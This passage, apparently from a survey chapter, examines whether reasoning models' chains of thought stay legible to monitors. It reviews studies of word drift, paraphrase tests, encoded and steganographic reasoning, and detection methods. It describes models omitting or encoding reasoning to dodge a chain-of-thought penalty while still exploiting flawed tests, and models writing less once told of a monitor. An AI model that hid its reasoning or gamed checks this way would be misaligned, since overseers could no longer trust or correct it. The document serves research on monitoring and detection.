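A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before it answers, and it reads this text as it writes. Because the same model does both, training changes both its writing and its reading, as it did with the paired agents. The reward usually depends only on the final result, such as whether a number is right or a program passes its tests.

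Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the chain of thought to a network's activations, since training shapes both only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. They see this as an opportunity for safety. Training discourages a model from showing an intent to misbehave in answers that people grade, but not in text that nobody grades, so a monitor, a program that reads the chain of thought, can look for signs of misbehavior there. However, the reward also doesn't require ungraded text to be readable.

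### How a reward for answers reaches the words

Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts the average reward, here 0.25, from the reward for each attempt. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training changes the model's weights in proportion to

sum over attempts of advantage × gradient of log P(attempt)

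The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training therefore pushes up the log-probability of every token in a correct attempt with the same weight, whether the token belongs to the decisive step or to an empty phrase.

Training can make a word more or less common by chance, even if the word has no effect on the answer. If the word appears in one right attempt and three wrong ones, the pushes cancel out (0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0). If it appears in both right attempts and three wrong ones, the pushes total 0.75 (2 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25), and training makes the word more common. On the next problem, chance may push it the other way. The pushes average out to about zero over many problems, but they don't return the word to its usual frequency, so its frequency can drift. A KL penalty would pull it back, but many recent training recipes leave that out.

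Reinforcement learning steadily raises the probability of a word that helps the model earn reward. The calculation is the same whether the word helps through its dictionary meaning or in some other way.

### Why the text may stay legible

Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words in their chains of thought as people do, because they learned from so much human writing before reinforcement learning. A written step such as "so the remainder is 3" is useful from the start, since the model can already predict what tends to follow it. A word with a private meaning helps only if the model both writes it in the right circumstances and responds to it correctly. Early in training the model probably does neither, so ordinary English starts with a large advantage.

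Hard problems also force a model to write something down. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can return to the bottom only as a written token. Suppose a model has 80 layers and each can complete at most one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 500 steps and each depends on the one before, the model can't finish it without writing down intermediate results.

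This argument shows that some of the model's reasoning has to pass through the text, but not that a person could follow it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens could in principle have completely different meanings for the model. They expect this to become more likely as developers use more computation for outcome-based training, because a smaller share of what shapes the model then comes from human writing and judgment.

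### Why it may become terse

Many developers limit the length of reasoning or penalize longer reasoning. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus 0.0001 for every token. The penalty for a 3,000-token chain of thought is then 0.3. If the model shortens it to 1,800 tokens by dropping articles, connecting words and explanations, the penalty falls to 0.18. The shorter version has the higher expected reward as long as accuracy drops by less than 12 percentage points.

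Terse text, such as a telegram or a mathematician's notes, can still be clear to someone who knows the subject. But a model only needs to write enough for its own use, and it may be able to fill in steps that a person cannot. A length penalty can also make a model leave important steps unwritten, which Korbak and colleagues list as one way monitoring could become less reliable.

### Odd uses of ordinary words

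*人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), whose title means roughly "Humans find AI harder and harder to understand", reports on a podcast interview with Bronson Schoen, who reads frontier models' chains of thought for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In the chains of thought Schoen studied, a few words, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade", became much more common during training than they are in normal English.

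Schoen estimates that these words had something close to their English meaning about a third of the time. In the other cases, their meaning was too vague to determine. For example, a chain of thought might mention "disclaimer illusions" and then return immediately to a mathematics problem. "Craft" was easier to interpret because it tended to appear when the model was about to turn its reasoning into an answer for the user.

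These examples include both structural and semantic drift. They resemble the translation agents' use of "punk", except that here the usage developed within a single model. Schoen attributes it to the lack of any pressure to keep the language of a chain of thought close to standard English. That explains why odd words can survive, but not what they do. "Marinade" could be a useful signal to the model or a harmless pattern that spread by chance. Its frequency is compatible with both, and the proportions are one reader's estimates.

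### Text that helps without meaning what it says

Intermediate text can improve answers even when its content is irrelevant. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), transformers learned to solve mazes from examples that each contained a search trace followed by the solution. Some models learned from traces unrelated to the maze they accompanied. They did about as well as models that learned from correct traces, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

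The models in those experiments learned their traces from training examples, not through reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that a model can benefit from text whose meaning is useless, but not that reinforcement learning tends to produce such text. The extra tokens may help by giving the network more places to compute in parallel, whatever the tokens are.

For mathematics in ordinary language, the evidence points the other way. In 2025, Roger trained a model at Anthropic to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering competition problems. It did poorly, as did a model trained to answer without reasoning. Extra tokens alone were evidently not enough for these problems, so the content of normal reasoning, its wording, or both mattered.

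### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Those runs were controls for a larger experiment, in which Roger tested how much the wording contributed. Roger had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase 10,000 chains of thought that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in mathematics. Roger then started from the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before any reinforcement learning, and trained one copy to imitate the original texts and another to imitate the paraphrases. Training one model to imitate another's output is called distillation.

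If the original model had hidden useful information in its wording, the paraphrases should have lost some of it, and the second copy should have done worse. Roger's estimates imply that the two copies' accuracy differed by about 1.4 percentage points on 1,500 answers to problems from the MATH collection, a gap that chance could easily produce in a sample of that size. By contrast, reasoning in words raised accuracy by more than 50 points over answering directly.

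Roger used this to set a rough upper limit on how much hidden information in the wording could have contributed. He assumed that paraphrasing destroyed at least a fifth of any such information. If losing a fifth accounted for 1.4 points, all of it could account for at most five times as much, or about 7 of the 50 points. By the same calculation, a gap of 5 points would have allowed hidden information to account for 25 points, and Roger said a gap of that size in a newer model would be very concerning.

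The calculation assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the information lost, which might not be true. If a model repeated each hidden signal several times, for example, destroying a fifth of the copies might not lower accuracy. Roger also mentioned that a small part of the visible reasoning might be responsible for most of the 50 points.

### Did the paraphrases remove the structure?

A paraphraser can change every sentence and still preserve a pattern. If it always replaces one phrase with the same alternative, the alternative signals whatever the original phrase did. The new copy could learn the altered pattern from its training examples without losing accuracy. A good score could therefore mean either that the original text had no hidden signals or that the paraphraser preserved them.

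Roger answered that the paraphrases looked substantially more uniform than the originals, and that the paraphraser chose its words partly at random. Both changes would weaken a pattern, so it is unlikely that all the structure survived, but the figure of a fifth is still a judgment from reading the texts.

In another version, Roger had the chains of thought paraphrased in separate chunks, which made their style less consistent, and accuracy was slightly lower. This could mean that paraphrasing in chunks removed more of a code, but inconsistent text may also be harder to imitate. Four weaker base models did much worse overall than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base, but it made little difference whether they were trained on the original or paraphrased texts.

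Deleting words at random had a similarly ambiguous result. Roger found that removing 5% of the words from the training texts lowered accuracy a little, and removing 20% lowered it a lot. The drop was about the same for originals and paraphrases. If only the originals had contained a fragile code, one would expect a larger drop for them.

The experiment also tested a case in which the model had little to gain from a code. The original model had plenty of room to reason, so it had no strong need to compress its thoughts, and it had nothing to conceal when doing mathematics. Roger thinks the result mostly rules out one worry, that even mild length limits would push models into hidden reasoning because English is so inefficient. Paraphrasing also would not remove a code in the content, like the hypothetical white jacket in the descriptions of internal states.

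### Paraphrasing while the model reasons

Paraphrasing the text during use would be more direct. A program could stop the model after every paragraph or so, have another model reword the latest passage, and let the first model continue from the new version. The first model would then never read its own wording. If it still reached the right answers, its later steps could depend only on what the paraphrases preserved.

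Roger made an exploratory attempt at this, and accuracy fell. The drop is hard to interpret because the model had never had to continue from passages that a paraphraser had rewritten, and because Roger found that cutting the reasoning into chunks lowered accuracy by itself. Paraphrasers also make mistakes, and one wrong sign or missing condition can ruin a long calculation.

Experimenters could first train the model to cope with the interruptions, but the test would then be less informative, as it would be for descriptions trained against paraphrasers. They could instead train a model on unparaphrased chunks to measure the effect of the interruptions separately and subtract it.

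### What a penalty on the text rewards

So far the reward has depended only on the answer. Developers may also want to influence the reasoning itself, for instance to remove offensive remarks or to discourage a model from planning to cheat. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought …*, write the resulting reward as

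reward = task score − penalty on the chain of thought

Suppose a model passes a set of programming tests half the time when it solves them honestly, and 90% of the time when it uses a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the tests. Developers subtract 0.3 from the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions the shortcut.

| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.6 |
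| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 |

Raising the penalty above 0.4 would give honest work a higher reward than a shortcut the model mentions. It would not change the last row, so the model would still get the highest reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

The last row assumes that the model can carry out the shortcut without writing about it. If so, it can leave the subject out (omission). If the shortcut requires written planning, omission would make it fail, and the model could keep the full reward only by planning in words that the penalty misses (encoding). A developer who sees only that the forbidden subject has disappeared cannot tell whether the model is omitting it, encoding it, or no longer taking the shortcut.

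Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model at OpenAI against a monitor that penalized some of its reasoning. The penalized reasoning disappeared from the text, but the misbehavior continued. On present evidence, the model simply omitted that reasoning. As Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) point out in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, nobody showed that the model needed the missing text for its computation.

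### Skaf and colleagues' test for encoding

Skaf and colleagues chose tasks for which their model did need the text, such as multiplying two numbers and keeping track of a coin through a series of flips. They trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, and penalized it for using any of a list of words and symbols that it would normally use in its working. In successful runs, the model replaced the penalized strings with others and otherwise solved the problems as before.

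To check that the replacements mattered, they made the model continue from an opening that always gave the same state for the coin, whatever the true state was. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the same opening but no state, accuracy stayed at 98%. This was therefore encoding, because the model was using the replacements in its next steps.

The reasoning was hidden from the program that applied the penalty, which only looked for exact strings, but not necessarily from a person. In the multiplication task, the replacements were close in meaning to the strings they replaced, so a person could have followed the working easily, and the text was still legible as defined here. In the coin task, the replacements had no such connection, though a person who knew the task might have worked out what they stood for.

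In a third task, the model replaced names that the penalty had never covered, so it had learned something more general than a list of substitutions. These experiments were small and used a crude monitor, and the researchers present the coin result as a proof of concept. The experiments still show that penalizing certain words can change the words a model uses without changing its method.

### Indirect pressure, and a reward for being informative

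Training may change the chain of thought even if the developer never grades it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, it may influence their ratings and, through them, later training. Korbak and colleagues also describe a slower effect. When developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the shortcuts that remain after several generations of models will tend to be the ones the monitor missed.

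Developers could instead reward the text for saying more. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a final stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which for a given problem one can write as

average of [log P(output | problem, chain of thought) − log P(output | problem)]

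Suppose a model is about to choose option B. If B has a probability of 0.25 given the problem alone and 0.9 given the problem and the chain of thought, the reward is the difference in log probability, ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28. An empty chain of thought scores zero, so the reward discourages the model from leaving out its reasoning. The reward uses no monitor, so it doesn't train the model to get past one.

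The formula doesn't require the information to be readable by people. A chain of thought in a private code would score the same 1.28 if it raised the probability of B by as much. However, Bakker and Anwar also measured how well monitors worked afterward. They tested three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved in all three.

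### Hidden messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning

Researchers use "steganography" for several different abilities. Skaf and colleagues call their result steganographic because a monitor missed text that the model needed. Schulz and colleagues would call it encoded reasoning, since the text made no attempt to look like something else. Their distinctions are more useful here:

| Behavior | Does the model work something out in the text? | Does the text look ordinary? |
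|---|---|---|
| Hidden messaging | No, it passes on information that it already has | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | No, a reader can see that something is odd |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes, it appears to be about another subject |

Roger's earlier attempt to make a model convey a color through a film review tested hidden messaging. Schoen's odd words might be a mild form of encoded reasoning, if they turn out to contribute to the model's reasoning at all. A reader can at least notice encoded reasoning, and researchers may be able to decode it from the model's internal states.

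Steganographic reasoning combines the difficulties of hidden messaging and encoded reasoning. At each step the model has to read an earlier result out of its own disguised text, compute the next one and disguise that, while also writing something sensible about the apparent subject. *NEST* reports that frontier models could often hide short sequences they were given, but that hiding their working while solving a problem helped no more than writing meaningless filler. Schulz and colleagues found that models readily learned hidden messaging and encoded reasoning, but mostly learned steganographic reasoning only from worked examples. When the visible task left unusually many arbitrary choices open, however, models could learn steganographic reasoning by every method they tried.

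Developers would like to argue that if a dangerous plan requires long reasoning, and the chain of thought contains no such reasoning, then the model is probably not carrying out the plan. Steganographic reasoning would defeat this safety argument because it is hidden in ordinary-looking text, but encoded reasoning would not, because a monitor could treat unreadable text as a warning.

Schulz and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. One possible reason is that it is hard to learn. Training may also have put too little pressure on the chain of thought to make hiding reasoning useful, or models may have too little control over what they write there. These last two conditions could change even if steganographic reasoning remains hard to learn.

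### Can models control their reasoning text?

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) tested whether 13 reasoning models could control their chains of thought when instructed to, for example by using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The researchers combined such instructions with problems from existing benchmarks to make more than 13,000 tasks. Depending on the model, between 0.1% and 15.4% of the chains of thought followed the instruction.

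The models often wrote in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so the failures were not due to misunderstanding. Telling them that someone was monitoring them improved their control only slightly. The researchers also ran a prompt optimizer to find wording that would improve control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

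Larger models had somewhat more control, and all models had less when they reasoned for longer. In OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. One would expect something like this if the reward strengthens whatever habits lead to right answers, whether or not the model follows instructions about style. The model may also have become worse at following instructions of any kind.

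The tests measure only whether a model can shape its text when asked. OpenAI took the low scores as good news, because a model that cannot write in lowercase on request is unlikely to be able to disguise a plan. But odd words and private codes can arise through training without any instruction, so a model could score zero and still write text that nobody understands.

By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model GPT-6 Astra had reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as finding that Astra's chains of thought were often shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which is another case of omission. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganographic reasoning in Astra, and concluded that the risk of evasion may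 largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning.

In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase control. The OLMo result, which seems to conflict with this, came from one small model with one kind of training. Reinforcement learning that includes many tasks with detailed instructions could well have a different effect from training on mathematics alone. Pachocki and colleagues also found that base models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing anything down. If so, ordinary progress in language modeling will make it easier for models to leave reasoning out of their chains of thought.

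### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, found the same trend in several developers' models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the institute expected.

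凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests could only manage problems of about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is large, and it weakens the argument that hard problems force a model to write out its working. The argument still holds for long enough calculations, but they now have to be longer than before.

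Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning when told to. They still had trouble doing so when the reasoning was tens of thousands of words long, which agrees with OpenAI's finding in March that models have less control over their reasoning as it gets longer. The tests used explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often models do this in normal use.

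Models can also notice that someone may be reading their chains of thought. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them about a monitor. A model that adjusts its chain of thought for a reader is behaving as if the text were graded, and the text becomes less candid and so less useful for monitoring.

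According to 凤凰网科技, AISI sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or that takes long reasoning to carry out.

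## Tests that tell meaning from hidden signal

An experimenter can test for a hidden signal by rewording the text, removing parts of it, giving it to another reader or looking inside the model that processes it. These tests fail in different ways, so several together are more convincing than one alone.

### Rewording the text

Paraphrasing a text should preserve most of its effect on a model if the effect comes from the text's meaning, and remove most of it if the effect comes from a signal in the wording.

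How much of its effect a text normally loses when paraphrased depends on the model. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that frontier reasoning models are much less sensitive to paraphrase than research on earlier models would suggest. A drop that was normal in 2023 could therefore be a sign of hidden signal today. The fairest comparison is with the drop from paraphrasing human-written text that has a similar effect on the same model.

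Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how many hidden bits survive a paraphrase. An encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of n bits in its answer. A second model paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. A judge also rated the answers before and after, because a paraphraser could remove every hidden bit by ruining the text. If the decoder recovers a fraction f of the strings exactly, the estimated number of surviving bits is

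n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

For long strings this is a little under f × n. For example, a 30-bit string that the decoder recovers 5% of the time counts as about 1.2 bits. The formula can give too low an estimate because it counts a string with one wrong bit as a complete failure, but two other estimates gave similar results.

The encoders used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the paraphraser was GPT-3.5. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a fairly weak paraphraser because a strong one might recognize a hidden message and preserve it. After paraphrasing, almost every method conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. By comparison, Llama 2's answers to general questions averaged about 780 bits of entropy. Paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of answers to math problems but noticeably lowered it for general questions.

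Even a good paraphraser can let some long messages through. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each independently detect a hidden 30-bit message 90% of the time. The message gets through when the paraphraser misses it and the decoder detects it, which happens 9% of the time, so about 2.7 bits get through on average.

The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from 2023 models and simple methods that people designed. Roger and Greenblatt warned that models with long training might find methods that people would not. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals carried by the pattern of ideas in a text can survive ordinary paraphrase, but that paraphrasing that targets the specific pattern removes much of the signal.

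### When the paraphrase is too mild or too aggressive

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested paraphrasers on six signals they had planted. They trained a model to hide one fact about an applicant in a summary of a loan application, and to decide from the summary whether to grant the loan. The correct decision depended entirely on the hidden fact. Two of the signals were in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the content.

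One paraphraser followed mild instructions adapted from Roger's distillation experiment on chains of thought, and the other was told to disrupt every possible channel while keeping the meaning. With the original summaries, the model decided correctly every time, compared with half the time for guessing.

| Location of the signal | Accuracy after mild paraphrase | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrase |
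|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first signal | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second signal | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first signal | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second signal | 50% | 52% |
| Content, first signal | 100% | 95% |
| Content, second signal | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six signals. The aggressive one disrupted all four signals in the formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one case it turned an applicant's annual expenses into monthly expenses, a twelvefold error. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the signals in the content, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve.

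A hidden signal may therefore be present even when paraphrasing causes little loss of function, and a large loss may only mean that the paraphraser damaged the meaning. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the distillation experiment cannot settle whether a model encodes its reasoning. That seems logically right, but their evidence is less damaging to Roger's result than it may appear, because they taught their model clean signals from examples. Signals that arise by themselves in training may be noisier and easier to disrupt. A loan summary also leaves more room for choosing what to mention than the solution to a math problem does.

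Experimenters can reduce both errors by having a separate judge compare the facts in the two versions, and by running the paraphraser on ordinary text to see how much damage it does. If training already included a paraphraser, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests switching afterward to one that is as different as possible, in the hope that it will remove signals adapted to the first.

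### Removing, reordering and replacing parts

If a text is legible, a reader should be able to predict which parts matter. Deleting "in French" from a request should change the answer more than deleting "please". If the parts that seem irrelevant matter most, the text may contain a hidden signal.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this idea to the reasoning of 16 frontier models. The tests remove one sentence at a time, present each sentence alone, and shuffle the order of the sentences. In most of the models, individual sentences had little influence on the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on grade-school math, where 54% of its sentences were necessary. A sentence that the answer doesn't depend on is unlikely to carry a useful signal, whether hidden or open. But removing one sentence at a time can miss a signal that the text repeats, just as removing single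 words from an optimized prompt can.

Reordering a text can help detect a hidden signal only if the text's meaning doesn't depend on the order. For example, a list of independent rules should work about as well in any order, so a large drop in performance after shuffling would suggest a signal in the order. Shuffling individual words also destroys the meaning, so it reveals much less, as it did with the trained descriptions.

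Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, combine removal and paraphrase with a third test, in which they replace the reasoning with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. The combination should separate several explanations:

| How the model uses its written reasoning | Remove it | Paraphrase it | Replace it with unrelated text |
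|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on its ordinary meaning | Answer suffers | Little change | Answer suffers |
| Relies on a code in the wording | Answer suffers | Answer suffers | Answer suffers |
| Computes internally while writing filler | Answer suffers | Little change | Little change |
| Decides first and justifies afterward | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

A code in the content would produce the first pattern, so these three tests could not tell it from ordinary reasoning.

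Liu and colleagues score each test by the change in the probability p of the model's original answer. For paraphrase the score is

[log p(after) − log p(before)] / −[log p(after) + log p(before)]

A score of zero means no change, and a score near −1 means the answer has become very improbable. The scale can exaggerate small effects when the model is nearly certain. A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 scores −0.21, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 scores −0.34. Comparing scores with a baseline is therefore safer than judging them by their size. Liu and colleagues compare each model with its unaltered version.

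They trained copies of the small reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think to show each of the three unhealthy patterns on three kinds of puzzle. Each test identified its intended pattern, although the paraphrase test became less sensitive late in training on one puzzle. The coded reasoning was conspicuous, so the experiment gives little evidence about subtler codes. Removing or replacing a model's reasoning also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, which can lower its accuracy even if its reasoning is healthy.

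A closer control keeps the style of the text and breaks only the suspected link between wording and hidden information. Roger and Greenblatt trained GPT-3.5 to encode an intermediate result in its choice among harmless sentences, which raised its score on a task from 54% to 80%. When they trained it to choose among the same sentences at random, it did no better than when it answered directly. The improvement must have come from the information encoded in the choice, because the random version used the same sentences and amount of text.

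### Giving the text to an unrelated reader

A text that works through its meaning should also help other competent models, whereas one that exploits a quirk in a single model's weights should help only that model. But success with a second model is limited evidence that a text is legible, because models can share associations that people don't have. Duan and colleagues' garbled strings, for example, also worked on models that weren't used in the search. Kervadec and colleagues suggest that unnatural prompts may transfer because most models have a similar architecture and learn from overlapping web text.

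In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in a cipher. Uninformed readers based on GPT-4.1 got more information from the coded text than readers based on the newer GPT-5. This could be because models from the same family share more habits, though Anwar and colleagues note that GPT-5's stricter safeguards might also explain it.

A failure to transfer is ambiguous too. The second model may lack the necessary knowledge, or it may already do what the text recommends. An instruction to check units, for example, won't help a model that always checks them.

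People are the most relevant readers, since the definition of meaning refers to them. Experimenters can show them the text without any model output and ask them to pick its actual effect from several options. If they succeed, the effect can be predicted from the text's meaning. If they fail, the text may still work on every available model, even though people can't tell what it does by reading it.

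### What informed and uninformed readers gain

Anwar and colleagues define steganography by comparing two readers of similar ability. The informed reader knows how the writer hides information, and the uninformed reader does not. Each reader does a chosen task with and without the text:

gain = best score with the text − best score without it

steganographic gap = informed reader's gain − uninformed reader's gain

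The normalized gap is the gap divided by the informed reader's gain, which gives the share of the text's usefulness that the uninformed reader misses. In one experiment, a model learned to track a coin using code words. Its own text raised its accuracy by 52 percentage points, while a model that knew only some of the code words gained 37 points from the same text. The normalized gap was 1 − 37/52, or 0.29. It was 0.92 for a model that knew none of the code words and about zero when the writer and the reader were the same model.

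Cachin's definition requires a description of ordinary text, but nobody has a sample of chains of thought known to be free of hidden signals. Measuring the gap doesn't require such a description. It can even reveal a signal in text that is statistically identical to ordinary text, as long as the signal affects what the informed reader does.

The gap should be near zero for a legible text and positive for a hidden signal. It was positive for all six signals planted in loan summaries, including the two content signals that had survived both paraphrasers. The informed reader was always right, while a reader trained only on normal summaries was right between 48% and 74% of the time.

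A gap can also have causes other than a hidden signal. With one of the formatting signals, the uninformed reader scored only 48%, partly because the style of the summaries was unfamiliar. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style. A less capable reader can produce a gap too, so Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several readers.

The test can miss a signal if the task is badly chosen. In another experiment, the researchers enciphered the words of some solutions but left the numbers readable. When the task was to find the answers, both readers could use the numbers, so there was almost no gap between them. The gap was large when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being evaluated. The test can also miss a signal if its effects appear only later, or if the informed reader deliberately does badly.

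Two models might also share a signal that people would miss. In a further loan experiment, a model learned to convey the decision through the tone of its summary, and an untrained model could use the tone just as well. Anwar and colleagues do not count this as steganography because any capable model can read it. A person would probably notice the tone too. But if the association were less obvious, the gap between two models could be zero even though the text contained a hidden signal as defined here. Anwar and colleagues mention that people can be used as the uninformed readers, which brings the gap closer to a test of legibility.

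### Separating the writer from the reader

If a decoder doesn't recover a hidden message, the writer may have failed to encode it or the decoder may have missed it. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (October 2026), Tailor, Pan and colleagues separate these cases with what they call a rolewise decomposition. They collected 7,200 texts by asking three models, under six sets of instructions, to hide short messages in ordinary answers. A model then tried to recover each message. Separately, a program given the message checked whether any of a fixed set of rules could extract it from the text.

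In 168 texts, the program found a message that the model had missed. A test that relied only on the model would have counted these as failures to communicate. Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte has a similar limitation, since it reflects only what their decoders could recover, and more may have remained in the text.

The program also missed messages. It found no explanation for 946 of the 4,821 messages that the models recovered, partly because the writers often represented a message in a form that their instructions had not specified. After inspecting the texts, Tailor and colleagues added rules for some of these forms and found them in 706 texts. With the new rules, the share of Gemini-3.5-Flash's texts that contained a verifiable message rose from 43% to 71%, which moved the model from last to first among the three. The new rules matched none of 1,500 texts that the researchers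 paired with unrelated messages, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidences. When a program finds no message, it may only lack the right rule.

Successful recovery of a hidden message can also be misleading. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts to change one character of the hidden message. Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the edited one 4 times. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one 48 of 49 times. It was probably correcting the single changed character as if it were a typo, so its answer depended partly on which message made sense.

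The three models also differed greatly in how many messages they recovered. On one set of 158 texts, nearly all of them written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. In another test with 72 texts, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed 29 messages from symbols it had extracted itself and all 72 when given the correct symbols, so its main difficulty was finding the signal rather than decoding it. An uninformed reader may have the same difficulty, in which case a hint about where to look could close much of a steganographic gap.

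### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also compare a text's meaning with the content they recover from a model's activations. The two should roughly agree if the text is legible, but a hidden signal may appear in the activations as content missing from the text's meaning.

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (December 2025), Fang and Marks tried this without using any knowledge of the code. They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to think in a simple letter-substitution cipher and answer in English. They gave it 50 questions that each required two intermediate facts, such as who a famous person was and which state that person came from. It answered 72% correctly.

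Fang and Marks read the hidden reasoning with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word that layer favors. While the model was writing a word in cipher, the middle and later layers often favored its English translation. This worked best around layer 58. A smaller model turned these words into readable paragraphs, and another model scored the paragraphs against the true reasoning. The reconstructions were substantially better when Fang and Marks kept only the words the layer favored with high confidence.

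The smaller model could have invented some of the connections, since a person's name, a state and its capital suggest most of the argument. The cipher was also an easy case. The model learned it from English reasoning that the researchers translated letter by letter, and the limited form of training they used probably left the model's English representations intact. Fang and Marks warn that a code that develops in reinforcement learning might not correspond as closely to English.

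Another method doesn't need a readable message. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* describes models trained to take a four-letter secret from the prompt and hide it in a fluent answer. The models' perplexity and KL divergence can stay within the range that ordinary further training produces, so the researchers used linear probes on the models' activations instead. These probes tried to predict the secret itself, unlike the ones that distinguished optimized prompts from natural ones.

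The researchers had each trained model write 1,000 answers, each with a different secret, and took activations from four layers. They did the same with the original models, which also had the secret in their prompts but had not been trained to hide it. At the last layer, probes for individual bits of the secret usually reached 95% to 100% accuracy on the trained models and about 60% on the originals.

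They then ran a control in which the trained models scrambled the secret so that nobody could recover it from the text. A second kind of probe, which can be used without knowing the hiding method, predicted a numerical representation of the secret. Its predictions were closer to the truth for the trained models in six of eight cases. In one Llama model, the average similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.46 or 0.52, depending on the type of training. The probes for individual bits worked in only three of the eight cases.

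This is good evidence that a model can show internal signs of a hidden message even if nobody can decode the text. But the probes need examples with known secrets, so the investigator must already have an idea of what kind of information the model might be hiding. They can also give false alarms, since a model might track a secret for another reason, such as to avoid revealing it. A better comparison would include models trained to handle the same secrets openly.

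### A worked diagnosis

Suppose an optimizer finds this instruction for word problems: "Write down the unit of every quantity before you calculate." On 1,000 new problems, the instruction raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75%. An irrelevant instruction of the same length leaves accuracy at 60%, so added length alone doesn't explain the gain.

If several careful paraphrases average 73%, they preserve 13 of the 15 points gained. With 1,000 problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the remaining 2-point difference could be due to chance. This result supports an explanation based on meaning, but a signal in the content would also survive paraphrasing.

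If the paraphrases average 61%, they preserve only 7% of the gain. The effect then probably depends on particular wording, provided that the paraphrases kept the advice. To check this, the experimenter could paraphrase a human-written instruction that also raises accuracy to 75%. If its paraphrases also fall to about 61%, either the paraphraser is damaging instructions or the model is unusually sensitive to wording. If they stay near 73%, the large drop is specific to the optimized instruction, and a hidden signal becomes more likely.

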